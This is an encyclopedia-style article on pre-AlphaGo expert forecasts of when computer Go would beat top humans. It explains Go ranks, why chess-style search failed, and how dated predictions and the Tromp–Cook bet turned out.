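# Expert forecasts of computer Go before AlphaGo

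## Go, its ranks, and why chess methods failed

Computer Go is the field of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play the board game Go. For most of the field's history, these programs were weak. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, an ordinary club player could still beat the best Go program. From the 1990s until 2015, Go programmers, professional players, computer scientists and journalists predicted when a machine would beat the best humans at Go, with estimates ranging from a few years to more than a century. AlphaGo, built by the London company Google DeepMind, did so in matches between October 2015 and May 2017. Many of the forecasts rest on how Go players measure strength and on why chess methods failed in Go.

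### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines (beginners often start on 9 by 9). Stones never move once placed. A player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying the last empty point next to it, and removes it from the board. Another rule forbids recaptures that would repeat the same position forever. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Black moves first, so White usually receives a few points in compensation, called komi. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or "eyes", cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Experienced players can tell which groups will never make two eyes, so they treat those stones as dead and stop playing long before anyone has captured them.

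### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur ranks run in two stretches. According to Nihon Ki-in's *Dan and Kyu ranks*, a page from Japan's Go association, a player who understands what it means to threaten a capture is already 25 kyu. Kyu numbers fall as the player improves, down to 1 kyu, and then dan numbers rise from 1 dan to 8 dan. (Many associations stop at 7.)

One rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before play begins. A 3 kyu is five ranks below a 3 dan (the steps up are 2 kyu, 1 kyu, 1 dan, 2 dan and 3 dan), so with five stones the 3 kyu should win about half of their games. Without the stones, the 3 dan would nearly always win. Chess has no comparable unit. The British Go Association's *A Comparison of Chess and Go* notes that chess players rarely use handicaps, which change the game dramatically, whereas handicaps in Go leave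 the strategy and tactics much the same.

No one calibrates Go ranks worldwide, so the same rank can mean different levels of skill in different places. Many programs earned their ranks on KGS, an online Go server that rates programs and people on one scale. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes that scale as slightly weaker than the European one, close to the American and rather stronger than the Japanese. A program rated 3 dan on KGS was therefore a better player than a Japanese 3 dan diploma would suggest.

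A rank that a program earned against players who didn't know it could also badly overstate how it would do against someone who had studied it. *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001), a survey by two French researchers who wrote Go programs themselves, reports that Handtalk, the leading program of the mid-1990s, received a Japanese 3 kyu diploma for winning its games against human players. In 1998 the professional Janice Kim gave the same program more than twenty stones and won. By the survey's rule of thumb, a low-ranked professional is worth about 5 dan on the amateur scale, and twenty stones below that is 16 kyu, thirteen ranks below the diploma. The survey attributes such losses to opponents who know a program's weaknesses and can therefore beat it easily.

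### The distance to a top professional

Professionals have a separate scale, from 1p to 9p, with much smaller gaps between ranks, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone. On its page, the Nihon Ki-in lists the two scales side by side, with amateur 8 dan next to 9p, but it also calls the professional ranks "incomparably stronger", so ranks in the same row cannot be read as equivalent.

Go players disagree about both of the numbers needed to work out how many stones separate a strong amateur from a player like Lee Sedol, who was among the best in the world for a decade.

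Sources disagree about where 1p falls on the amateur scale. Bouzy and Cazenave put it at about 5 dan, while European ratings put it at 7 dan. Players also disagreed in the 2013 forum thread *Amateur vs Professional*. A user called gowan saw no sizable gap between the best amateurs and ordinary professionals, and cited Sakai Hideyuki, a world amateur champion who turned professional and started at 5p. Another player thought that only a few exceptional players fell in the overlap between the two groups.

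The second number is the distance from 1p to the top. Bill Spight (2016), in *The strength differences between professional levels is*, a thread on the same forum, traced how this gap had shrunk. Four centuries ago a 9 dan would have given the lowest professional rank four or five stones, and a century ago three. A ranking system from around 1980 set the difference at two and a half. Professionals have since stopped giving each other handicaps, so the games that would measure the gap are no longer played. Because 9p is the highest rank, it covers the reigning champion along with many players the champion would expect to beat. Another poster in the thread cited a match in which Lee Sedol beat a group of Western professionals even after giving them three stones, but called this a very weak signal. A third objected that Lee's opponents were the first American professionals, who were still some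 way below their Asian counterparts.

This uncertainty affects forecasts of when a program will match the best players. For a program that plays at 6 dan amateur, the gap is one and a half stones if 1p equals 5 dan amateur and the best players are two and a half stones stronger than 1p. If 1p equals 7 dan and the best players are three stones stronger, the gap is four stones. A forecaster who expects programs to gain one rank a year would predict eighteen months in the first case and four years in the second.

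Handicap games against professionals gave a third, larger estimate of the distance to the top. In 2008 the program MoGo beat an 8p who had given it nine stones, and its opponent judged it to be 2 or 3 dan. Adding nine ranks to that places an 8p at 11 or 12 dan on an amateur scale that stops at 7 or 8. A single win does not show that nine stones was the fair handicap, but it suggests that the top may be further away than the rank tables imply.

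Ratings do not solve this problem, because servers and federations mostly calculate them from results in even games. Spight gives the example that a 2 dan might beat a 1 dan 60 percent of the time, while a 9 kyu might beat a 10 kyu only 53 percent, although one rank separates each pair. The number of rating points equal to one stone changes as players get stronger, and it is least certain at the top, where forecasters needed it.

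### How a chess program searches

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe the standard method for building a superhuman chess program. The program lists every legal move, then every reply, and so on, building a tree of positions until it runs out of time or memory. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with an evaluation function, a formula that needs no further play. In chess, a simple formula can add up the values of the pieces, with a queen counting for more than a bishop, and adjust for how well each piece is placed. The program then works back to the present position, assuming each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Pruning speeds up the search by dropping branches that a sensible opponent would never allow. Programs using the same method beat the best humans at checkers and Othello.

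Go's first obstacle is the branching factor, the average number of legal moves in a position. It is about 35 to 40 in chess and about 250 in Go. Looking three moves ahead (the program's move, the reply, and the program's next move) gives:

| Game | Calculation | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 × 35 × 35 | 42,875 |
| Go | 250 × 250 × 250 | 15,625,000 |

Go has about 364 times as many positions at that depth, and the ratio grows sevenfold with every further move. At six moves deep, a machine that scores a billion positions a second would finish the chess tree in about two seconds and the Go tree in nearly three days. In the best case, pruning cuts the count in both games to roughly its square root. A six-move search then examines about as many positions as the table shows for three moves, but Go still requires about 364 times as many as chess.

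Faster hardware narrows the gap slowly. Without pruning, searching one move deeper in Go takes 250 times as much computation. That requires computer speed to double about eight times, compared with about five times in chess.

### The missing evaluation function

Schaeffer and colleagues called the second obstacle the bigger one, and Bouzy and Cazenave had already called it the biggest problem in computer Go. A Go stone has almost no value of its own. Its value depends on whether its group will live, which can depend on stones on the other side of the board.

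A program can score a Go position quickly by counting the intersections that Black occupies or surrounds and subtracting the same count for White. Bouzy and Cazenave explain that this formula is useless in practice because it is accurate only when the board is so full that nothing is left to judge. Human games on the full-size board last around 250 moves, because the players agree on which stones are dead and stop. When Bouzy and Cazenave had a program play itself until the formula worked, the games took about 720 moves, which is further than any search could look ahead.

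Programmers therefore had to write the human judgement into the formula. Bouzy's program Indigo first worked out which stones belonged together, running small searches to check whether the opponent could cut them apart. It then estimated how many eyes each group could make and compared weak groups with their enemy neighbours. It marked groups that failed every test as dead and gave them to the other side. This changed the surroundings of the remaining groups, so Indigo repeated the process until no more died, and then counted the points. One mistake about whether a group was alive or dead could make the whole total wrong. The procedure was also far too slow to run on millions of positions, since it contained searches of its own, whereas evaluation in chess is a quick step at the end of a search.

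Even a correct count of territory would have missed much of what makes a move good. In *Counting the Score*, his account of his Go program Explorer, Müller wrote that many necessary defensive moves add little to a player's territory, and some seem to reduce it. In his experience, a program that looked only at territory played greedily and overextended itself. He also gave an example where judging each part of the board separately fails. White holds two corners, each secure on its own, but one Black move threatens both. White can answer only one threat and loses the other corner. In his introduction to a special Go issue of the ICGA Journal (2002), the computer scientist Keh-Hsun Chen wrote that no one had yet developed a reasonably good evaluation function for complex positions, and he called chess-style look-ahead "powerless" in Go.

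Small boards suggest that evaluating positions was a bigger obstacle than the size of the game. Go on a 9 by 9 board has about 10^40 possible positions, fewer than the 10^50 of chess, and its game tree is smaller too. Yet Bouzy and Cazenave found that programs in 2001 were still weak at it against humans. They blamed the evaluation function and rejected the explanation that few people had worked on the small board. The comparison with chess is imperfect, since an empty 9 by 9 board offers 81 first moves, more than a chess position usually does. But their other example supports the same conclusion. Go-moku, a five-in-a-row game, has about 10^100 positions on a 15 by 15 board, and a program had already solved it completely.

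A forecaster who blamed the branching factor could estimate a date from how fast computers were improving. That method didn't work for anyone who blamed the evaluation function, because they were waiting for a new idea, and its arrival couldn't be predicted from a trend. The idea that came was Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing it out to the end many times, partly at random, instead of using a formula.

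### The matches that settled it

AlphaGo combined that kind of search with neural networks trained to suggest moves and judge positions. DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced its first result on 27 January 2016, almost four months after the games, which were played in private at the company's London office. They called it the first time a program had beaten a professional, which is true only of even games on the full board. Programs had already beaten professionals with handicap stones, and in August 2009 Fuego won an even game on the 9 by 9 board against Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players.

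| Opponent | Date | Standing at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | 5–9 October 2015 | 2p, reigning European champion | AlphaGo won 5–0 |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 9p, winner of many world titles | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| Ke Jie | May 2017 | 9p, ranked first in the world | AlphaGo won 3–0 |

Three games are a small sample, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, cautioned that beating Ke Jie did not by itself show that AlphaGo was the stronger player overall. Grace still considered 2017 a reasonable date for AI reaching the top human level, partly because a version DeepMind revealed that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

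Beating a professional and beating the world champion are different targets. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in October 2015, and beat the world champion in March 2016 or May 2017, depending on whether Lee Sedol or Ke Jie counts as the champion. A forecaster who thought title holders were two or three stones stronger than a 2-dan professional, and who expected programs to gain a rank a year, would have expected the two events to be years apart, but the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were only five months apart.

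## Forecasts of decades or a century, 1990 to 2006

Before 2006, forecasters judged computer Go by knowledge-based programs, for which programmers wrote the rules, patterns and local searches by hand. The best could challenge a casual player but could also lose to an expert who had given them a twenty-five-stone handicap. Most forecasters who gave a date for a computer champion put it decades away.

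### How the programs chose a move

For the 1997 FOST Cup, a computer Go tournament in Japan, the American computer engineer David Fotland outlined how his program, The Many Faces of Go, picked a move. It first determined whether the game was in its opening, middle or end, searched to determine whether any group in doubt would survive, and listed the groups that urgently needed attack or defence. It then looked for moves that served any of about 200 goals, each with its own value and a bonus for fitting the strategy. It had a library of 44,000 standard corner moves. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) reported that the program also recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones, each linked to a series of suggested moves. After this filtering, it seriously considered only 5 or 10 of the roughly 200 legal moves.

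Go4++, by the English programmer Michael Reiss, relied less on expert rules. As Reiss and Burmeister described it, the program used about 15 general patterns to find the 50 most promising moves. It then tried each one, estimated the territory that would result, and played the move with the best total. It therefore looked one move ahead on the whole board, although its evaluation included smaller searches for local fights. Reiss was only 2 kyu, weaker than most rival programmers, but this mattered less because Go4++ calculated nearly everything from data about which stones could connect.

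Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor from Guangzhou, wrote Handtalk, the program that dominated tournaments from 1993 to 1997. He tried to quantify ideas that Go players usually leave vague. In one paper in the ICGA Journal, he estimated how much influence a wall of stones has over the empty area in front of it.

### How one group could lose a game

Like Indigo, all three programs had to judge which groups would live, because when a group dies, its territory is lost and neighbouring groups often die too. They also had to judge quickly, so programmers used shortcuts. Bouzy and Cazenave give the example of a rule that an enclosed area provides at most one eye if its boundary is shorter than six points, and at least two if its boundary is longer than ten. Such rules work only in simple positions.

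Even the best program made these mistakes against other programs. In *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000*, Müller goes through a 1994 game in which Handtalk lost to The Many Faces of Go. Handtalk's 99th move lost a group at the bottom of the board, and its 141st let a practically dead enemy group in the centre escape. Those two moves gave its opponent a big lead.

A strong human could provoke such mistakes on purpose. Müller, a 6 dan amateur, gave The Many Faces of Go a handicap of twenty-nine stones in August 1998 and won by six points, according to his *Two Representative Computer Go Games*. He reduced one of its corner groups to a single eye, and the program wasted many moves trying to save it. Later he killed another group by finding a link between two eyes that had each looked safe. Müller thought most of the program's moves were quite reasonable, and the program won that year's main computer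 tournament a few months later.

The best-known defeat of this kind was Handtalk's loss to Janice Kim, despite a handicap of twenty-five stones, at a conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. David Mechner, a doctoral student in neuroscience who had once trained in Tokyo to become a professional, commentated on the game. In *All Systems Go* (1998), he recalled that after a dozen moves Kim's stones were adrift, and some spectators suggested abandoning the game. But she had trapped two of Handtalk's stones. Handtalk correctly gave them up as lost, but it did not detect that Kim's trapping stones could also form a living group, which would threaten all of Handtalk's stones nearby. It never defended the nearby stones, and Kim won.

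Mechner, writing in the first 1998 issue of *The Sciences*, dates the game to July 1997. Bouzy and Cazenave date it to 1998, as does Müller, so either they misdated it or Kim beat the program twice.

Mechner judged that the loss put Handtalk at about 17 kyu, the level of someone who had been playing for a couple of months. Other results suggested it was stronger. According to the results page on computer-go.info, Handtalk received thirteen stones from three trainee professionals in 1995, each about amateur 6 dan, and beat two of them. That handicap would put it thirteen ranks below 6 dan, at 8 kyu. The same page notes that a person who plays one program repeatedly can improve their results by nine stones or more, which is as large as the gap between the two estimates. Forecasters in the late 1990s therefore lacked a reliable measure of the programs' current strength as well as a rate of progress.

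### The Ing prize

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan gave programmers a public measure of how far they had to go. Each year the winner of its computer tournament, the Ing Cup, played three local youth champions, typically 5 or 6 dan amateurs about twelve years old. The program began with a large handicap. After a success, the next prize was larger and the handicap smaller. To win the top prize, a program had to beat a top professional in a best-of-seven match of even games. Fotland's company, Smart Games, lists the prizes and their winners:

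| Handicap | Prize (New Taiwan dollars) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 stones | 100,000 | Goliath, 1991 |
| 14 stones | 150,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
| 12 stones | 200,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
| 10 stones | 250,000 | Handtalk, 1997 |
| 8 stones | 400,000 | None |
| Even game | 40,000,000 | None |

The top prize was worth about US$1.6 million, and the foundation offered it only until 2000. The New York Times joked that programmers were hoping for an extension of "another century or two".

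Between 1991 and 1997, the handicap in the table fell from sixteen stones to ten, or one stone a year. At that rate, a program would have played the twelve-year-olds even in about 2007 and a top professional even a few years later. That forecast would have been far more accurate than most of the actual ones. But the trend was based on a handful of short matches, and it had already stopped. No program won at eight stones before the offer ran out.

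Results of games between programs were little help in forecasting either. Müller noticed that by 2000 the leading programs tended to play peaceful games, in which both sides surrounded territory and avoided big fights. The programs had become better at judging groups since the 1980s, but this style rarely tested that ability, so a program could win tournaments and still have the weakness that Kim had exploited.

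### Why faster computers barely helped

The programmer Anders Kierulf told Katie Hafner for *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) that most Go programs could evaluate only a couple of dozen positions a second by the middle of a game. A typical chess program could evaluate about 300,000. On a computer ten times faster, a Go program could have evaluated some 240 positions a second, enough to look once at each legal move, but checking every reply to every move would have required tens of thousands of evaluations.

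In a more generous calculation, Mechner supposed that a Go program could discard all but fifteen or sixteen moves at each turn and evaluate 200 million positions a second, as fast as Deep Blue. It would still need seventy years to search as deeply as Deep Blue did in three minutes. And a search of any depth would be of little use while the program misjudged the final positions.

The programs' records support this view. If computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, they became about ten times faster between 1997 and 2002, yet Fotland told Hafner that those five years had brought only incremental improvements. Mechner reported that Chen had written Handtalk on an ancient PC, and concluded that the field had enough processing power but too few ideas. Hardware did matter for Go4++, which needed a powerful machine for its connection data.

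In chess, by contrast, forecasters had a trend to follow. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, credits a 1982 article by the computer scientist Ken Thompson with tying a chess program's strength to the depth of its search. Faster machines searched deeper, so forecasters could estimate future playing strength from expected computer speed. They had no such relation for knowledge-based Go programs.

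### A hundred years, thirty years, 2035

The longest of the well-known estimates came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go enthusiast. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, Hut told The New York Times that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program within a few months of taking up the game. Mechner's verdict on Handtalk was roughly the same. This comparison shows how weak programs were in 1997, but a forecast also depends on how fast they will improve. The article also quoted Fotland, Chen and Mechner, who had inside knowledge of the programs, and none of them gave a date in it.

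George Johnson, who wrote the article, asked Hut for his reaction after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut replied, as quoted in a follow-up article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Johnson recalled the hundred-year view as the prevailing wisdom of 1997. Other forecasters in the 1990s who gave dates expected a much shorter wait.

Mechner was one of them. At the start of 1998 he predicted that in thirty years a computer would beat "someone of Kim's caliber" without a handicap. He considered this forecast hopeful and said he was following "gingerly" in the footsteps of earlier optimists about artificial intelligence. His target was an ordinary professional, so his date for a world champion would presumably have been later. In the same article, he was too hopeful about the near future. He was writing a program with his friend Tim Klinger and expected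 that, if all went well, it would easily beat every other program, but it isn't in Smart Games' list of regular entrants and top-five finishers in the main tournaments.

David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, had the best record as a forecaster. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. He later correctly predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning world chess champion in 1997. In February 2016, he looked back on his Go forecasts in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. He had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. From then on he kept telling people that a program would reach world-champion level in about 2035.

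The 1994 forecast was easy, since a year later Handtalk still needed a twelve-stone handicap to beat children. In support of the 2035 forecast, Levy noted the number of possible moves but gave more weight to a problem he had met in no other strategy game. Strong Go players often cannot explain why one move is best or how much better one position is than another. They may say that a side has "better shape", which other strong players understand but a programmer cannot use. Levy reasoned that if programmers could not get this knowledge out of experts, progress would have to be slow. His argument supports a late date but not 2035 in particular, and he gave no calculation for that year.

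### What researchers and professionals expected

Researchers were more willing to describe why Go was difficult for computers than to predict when programs would overcome the difficulty. The closest to a formal forecast came from a group of Dutch computer scientists, who twice predicted how well programs would play a range of games ten years later. Hsu (2013) reproduces both sets of predictions in *Games solved*. In 1990, Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg predicted that programs would play full-board Go at "amateur" level in 2000, the lowest of their five classes. In 2000, van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck made the same prediction for 2010.

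Both forecasts were right, but "amateur" covers everyone from a beginner to a 7 dan. The term applied equally to Handtalk in the 1990s and to programs of about 1 dan in 2010. The forecasts ruled out a computer champion within ten years but did not cover the years after that.

The same researchers made bolder forecasts for the 9 by 9 board. The 1990 group expected programs to beat most human players by 2000, which was too optimistic, since Bouzy and Cazenave still found programs weak in 2001. The 2000 group expected programs to equal the best humans by 2010. Fuego's win over Chou Chun-hsun in 2009 suggests that this forecast was close to correct, though that was a single game.

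Other experts gave no specific year. In 2002 Reiss told Hafner that a program was unlikely to beat a strong human decisively any time soon, and he imagined people discussing the problem "for many decades to come". Bouzy and Cazenave wrote that Go programmers were still looking for their "cornerstone", a method that would do for Go what tree search had done for chess. Müller's survey *Computer Go* (2002) called the game one of the biggest challenges for game programmers. Keh-Hsun Chen was the most hopeful, suggesting in his ICGA Journal introduction that a breakthrough might not be far off. He was right, since Monte Carlo tree search arrived four years later.

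Bob Myers, who ran the website Intelligent Go, calculated when computers would be fast enough to play Go by chess methods. The Taipei Times reported his estimate in August 2006. Myers assumed that evaluating a Go position took at least 100 times as long as a chess position, and that each turn offered four times as many moves. He concluded that Go required 10^27 times as much computing power as chess. If computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, they would take about 135 years to reach that level, which gives a date in the 2140s.

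Most of that wait arises because Myers in effect assumed a search forty-one moves deep with no pruning, since getting from 100 to 10^27 takes about forty-one multiplications by four. With ideal pruning and a search fourteen moves deep, about what Deep Blue managed, the shortfall is a factor of 1.6 million, which computers would make up in 31 years, by 2037. The two dates are a century apart, and neither calculation accounts for the lack of a reliable evaluation function. Myers was explaining why brute force would not work, so his figure is a poor guide to when he expected another kind of program to succeed.

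The record is thinnest for professional players. Kim's game had a famous result, but there is no published date from Kim. Among those who named a year, Mechner, a former trainee, came closest to being a professional. Levy's forecasts come from his own recollection two decades later. Larger collections of dates from the period come from the programmer Darren Cook's 1997 survey and from the Foresight Exchange, an online prediction market.

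| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg | 1990 | Amateur level in 2000 | Correct |
| Levy | Before 1994 | No match win over a professional by 1994 | Correct |
| Levy | After 1994 | World-champion level in about 2035 | 2016 or 2017 |
| Hut | 1997 | A hundred years or longer | 2016 or 2017 |
| Mechner | 1998 | Even-game win over a professional like Kim in 2028 | October 2015 |
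| Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck | 2000 | Amateur level in 2010 | Correct |
| Myers | 2006 | Chess methods sufficient in the 22nd century | AlphaGo used other methods |

Every correct forecast in the table predicted that programs would still be weak on a date at most about ten years away. The forecasts that gave a date for success all put it too late, Mechner's by about thirteen years, Levy's by nearly twenty and Hut's by at least eighty.

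### Did a program need human knowledge first?

Most of these forecasters assumed that people had to put their own understanding of Go into a program before it could play well. "You have to make a program play smart like a person," Fotland said in 1997. The Stanford mathematician Daniel Bump, who worked on the program GNU Go, told Hafner that even a strong player does not know how his own mind works when he looks at a position. A wait of several decades was a sensible guess if programmers had to write down knowledge that players could not explain.

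The results in Go supported the assumption. Chess-style search had failed, and hand-built programs won the tournaments. Researchers had also tried programs that learned on their own, but Mechner reported that even the most sophisticated of these played like beginners and might lose to a bright newcomer playing a first game.

Other games offered contrary evidence. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro, judged positions with a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. It began with random moves and adjusted those numbers by playing against itself. Schaeffer reported that the latest version, which played as well as the best humans, had played nearly 1.5 million of these games. No expert had to tell Tesauro how much each position was worth. Schaeffer also observed that attempts to model human thinking in games had generally produced poor programs.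 He expected learning of the kind TD-Gammon used to become more prominent soon, along with Monte Carlo simulation, the sampling behind Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo later used both techniques.

There was also some evidence from Go. Bouzy and Cazenave described a very simple Monte Carlo program that used hardly any Go knowledge and still beat much more complex programs on the 9 by 9 board. They called the technique "surprisingly effective", but it had not yet worked on the full board, so a sceptic could reasonably discount this evidence.

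By 2006 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge had found a way around Levy's obstacle. The Taipei Times reported that the team had fed its program about 180,000 professional games, from which it learned which moves professionals chose. The professionals did not have to explain their moves. The program took a hundredth of a second per move and played at about 10 kyu. This was still weak, but the newspaper put the best existing program only one rank higher, at about 9 kyu. Charles Matthews, a 3 dan amateur in Cambridge, doubted that even the leading programs deserved their ranks.

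The forecasters were right that a strong program needed good judgement of positions, but wrong that people would have to write it in, as later programs showed. Fotland rebuilt The Many Faces of Go around Monte Carlo tree search, and Smart Games' *The Many Faces of Go, Version 12* states that this method, with very little Go knowledge, can beat any traditional knowledge-based program. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had learned partly from human games, but the version that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 trained only by playing against itself, according to Wikipedia's article on computer Go. Fotland had changed his mind by 2002, when he told Hafner that in the long run the only way to write a strong program was to have it learn from its own mistakes, though no one yet knew how.

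Some people assumed that Go required something close to general human intelligence. Johnson wrote in 1997 that a victory over a human champion would show that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". People who believed this were in effect also forecasting when AI would reach human level, so a century did not seem too long. Johnson withdrew the idea in 2016, quoting the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that AlphaGo could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules.

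The long-range forecasters also assumed that few people would work on the problem. Mechner complained that all the prize money in computer Go could not support one programmer, and that hobbyists dominated the field. Levy attributed his own error to not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would decide to take on Go. In 2002 Reiss already had an idea for a program that would learn by analysing professional games, but he told Hafner that he had not pursued it because it would have left him no time to update Go4++.

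## The 1997 survey, bet and prediction market

Piet Hut's hundred-year estimate was not the general view even in 1997. That year, Go programmers and others were so optimistic in a survey that one reader offered to bet $1,000 against them. Players of an online betting game put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 above 50%.

### Darren Cook's survey

Darren Cook, a British software developer living in Japan, asked people when a program would first reach 1 dan (shodan). According to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), he also asked when programs would beat world champions. The computer-go.info page about the bet mentions only the first question. Neither account gives the individual answers or a median.

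The best clue to the answers is the reaction of John Tromp, a Dutch researcher who played at 1 kyu, one rank below 1 dan. He wondered whether people would still make "such optimistic estimates" if they had to bet money on them, and offered to bet that no program would beat him before 2011. Many of the answers about 1 dan were therefore presumably well before that year.

Cook was working towards the same target. In his entry form for a 1997 tournament, he wrote that he had spent four years on a Go program, full-time since May, and wanted it to play at shodan level or above. The program was knowledge-based, relied on accurate evaluation and was designed to avoid deep search.

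Whether 1 dan looked close depended on how strong the programs already were. The page about the bet rates the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, and Handtalk had a Japanese diploma for 3 kyu. But computer-go.info records that in 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, then a 5 kyu amateur, gave Handtalk twenty stones and won. Taken literally, that result puts the program at 25 kyu, a beginner's rank, although Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament version. If programs improved by one rank a year, as they did in the Ing prize matches, a 3 kyu program would have reached 1 dan in 2000 and a 25 kyu program in 2022. The program Zen held a dan rank on KGS by 2009.

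The survey is weak evidence of what people expected about a computer champion, because only the answers to the second question would show this, and they are missing. A respondent could have expected a 1 dan program by 2005 and still agreed with Hut about the world champion.

### The terms of the bet

Cook accepted Tromp's offer. The bet called for ten games, but they had shortened the match to seven by the time they settled the bet in late December 2010 at the London Open Go Tournament. Each side had 90 minutes, followed by five minutes for every twenty moves.

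The original terms allowed Cook to use any program on any hardware he could bring to the playing site. He took this to mean the kind of equipment a serious enthusiast might have at home, perhaps two powerful networked machines but not twenty. Tromp thought a $5,000 limit was reasonable. Shortly before the match, they agreed that Cook would use a computer in the room for the first two games and could connect to a remote one after that. The bet therefore concerned affordable computers, whereas MoGo had used an 800-node supercomputer in its 2008 handicap win over a professional.

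A bigger complication was that Tromp had improved. He was 1 kyu in 1997, but his last European rating, from 2005, was a strong 2 dan. By the usual rule of thumb, a 1 dan wins about a third of even games against a 2 dan, so a program of exactly 1 dan would win a seven-game match against a 2 dan only about one time in six. Cook could have lost the bet even if he was right that a 1 dan program would exist by 2010.

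### Tromp's win in 2010

Most spectators expected Tromp to win. In a poll on the Go forum Life in 19x19, in the thread *Tromp v Machine* (2010), 28 of 37 voters chose him and three chose the machine, while the other six thought it depended on the computer. In a second poll, which closed the day before the match, in *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), Tromp had 22 votes out of 36 and the computer seven. (Five people voted for "Kasparov switches games to defend humanity".)

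Many of them argued that Tromp could study the program's weaknesses, while the program would learn nothing about him. Others doubted the programs' ranks. One European 1 dan, posting in *The Shodan Go Bet*, had just beaten a program with a 1 dan rank on KGS by more than 160 points. He then gave it three stones and won by more than 50, but narrowly lost two further handicap games.

John Fairbairn, another poster, thought people often didn't take games against programs seriously, and that professionals went easy on them out of politeness. Years earlier he had gone to Japan to help market a British program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A senior professional gave the program a handicap and, in Fairbairn's account, let it win. He contrasted this with a recent Go game in which the young professional Fujisawa Rina had announced that she would not go easy. She gave Erica, the new Computer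 Olympiad champion, a six-stone handicap and beat it soundly.

Cook could not use Zen, possibly the strongest program, because its author had decided not to take part, so he used the Monte Carlo version of The Many Faces of Go. For the first two games it ran on a machine not much more powerful than the ordinary computer on which Fotland rated it 1 dan. For the third, Cook rented roughly the computing power of a ten-core processor from Amazon.

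Tromp won the first four games, so the last three were unnecessary. The third was closer than the others, and one spectator thought the program lost it in the endgame. In the fourth, Tromp killed a group in the lower left corner. Another spectator suspected that the program had misjudged which groups in the lower corners were alive, and so had calculated for most of the game that it was ahead. Handtalk had lost to Janice Kim through a similar mistake.

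Four games are too few to support several posters' conclusion that the program was weaker than 1 dan. If a 1 dan wins a third of its games against a 2 dan, it will lose four in a row about 20 percent of the time. A program equal to Tromp would lose all four about 6 percent of the time. The result is therefore evidence against The Many Faces of Go being as strong as Tromp, but it fits a 1 dan program fairly well.

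### Zen's win in 2012

Tromp played again in January 2012, this time against Zen and with no money at stake. They played a best-of-five match on KGS, with Tromp connecting from New York and Zen from Japan, according to the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012). Zen ran on a computer with two six-core processors. In the forum thread *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*, whose title misnames Cook, hyperpape (2012) reported that Zen's author apparently expected this version to be half a stone to one stone weaker than the version ranked highest on KGS.

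The spectators had changed their minds since 2010. Of 39 voters in the thread's poll, 24 expected Zen to win, and 13 of those predicted the exact score. Zen led the first game by a lot but lost it, then won the next three. Tromp resigned the third game after only 65 moves. Commenters in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* thought he had played worse as the match went on. One suggested he was tired, since the games began at 8 p.m. and the last was on a Monday. Another, a British 4 dan, saw no need for excuses and thought Zen was simply strong.

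The same thread credits Tromp with predicting in 1997, correct to the year, when computers would overtake him. That is slightly too generous, because he had predicted only that he would not lose before a certain year, not that he would lose soon afterwards. He was also a stronger player by that year. A 1 dan program would have been the favourite against him in 1997, when he was 1 kyu. Nobody knows how he would have done against Zen in December 2010, when computer-go.info judged from Zen's KGS rank that it ought to be able to beat him. His forecast was still good, because he had correctly judged that programs would need more than a decade to beat an ordinary club player in a serious match.

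### From a 2 dan to a professional

The bet is weak evidence of when a program would beat a professional. By the estimates given earlier, the best players are five and a half to eight stones stronger than a 2 dan amateur. Neither Tromp nor Cook bet on how long programs would take to close that gap.

David Levy won his own ten-year bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Deep Blue beat Kasparov nineteen years later. Adding the same interval to Tromp's win could have suggested a computer Go champion in 2029. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a little over five years after Tromp's win, even though Levy, an International Master, was much closer in strength to his game's champion than Tromp was to Lee.

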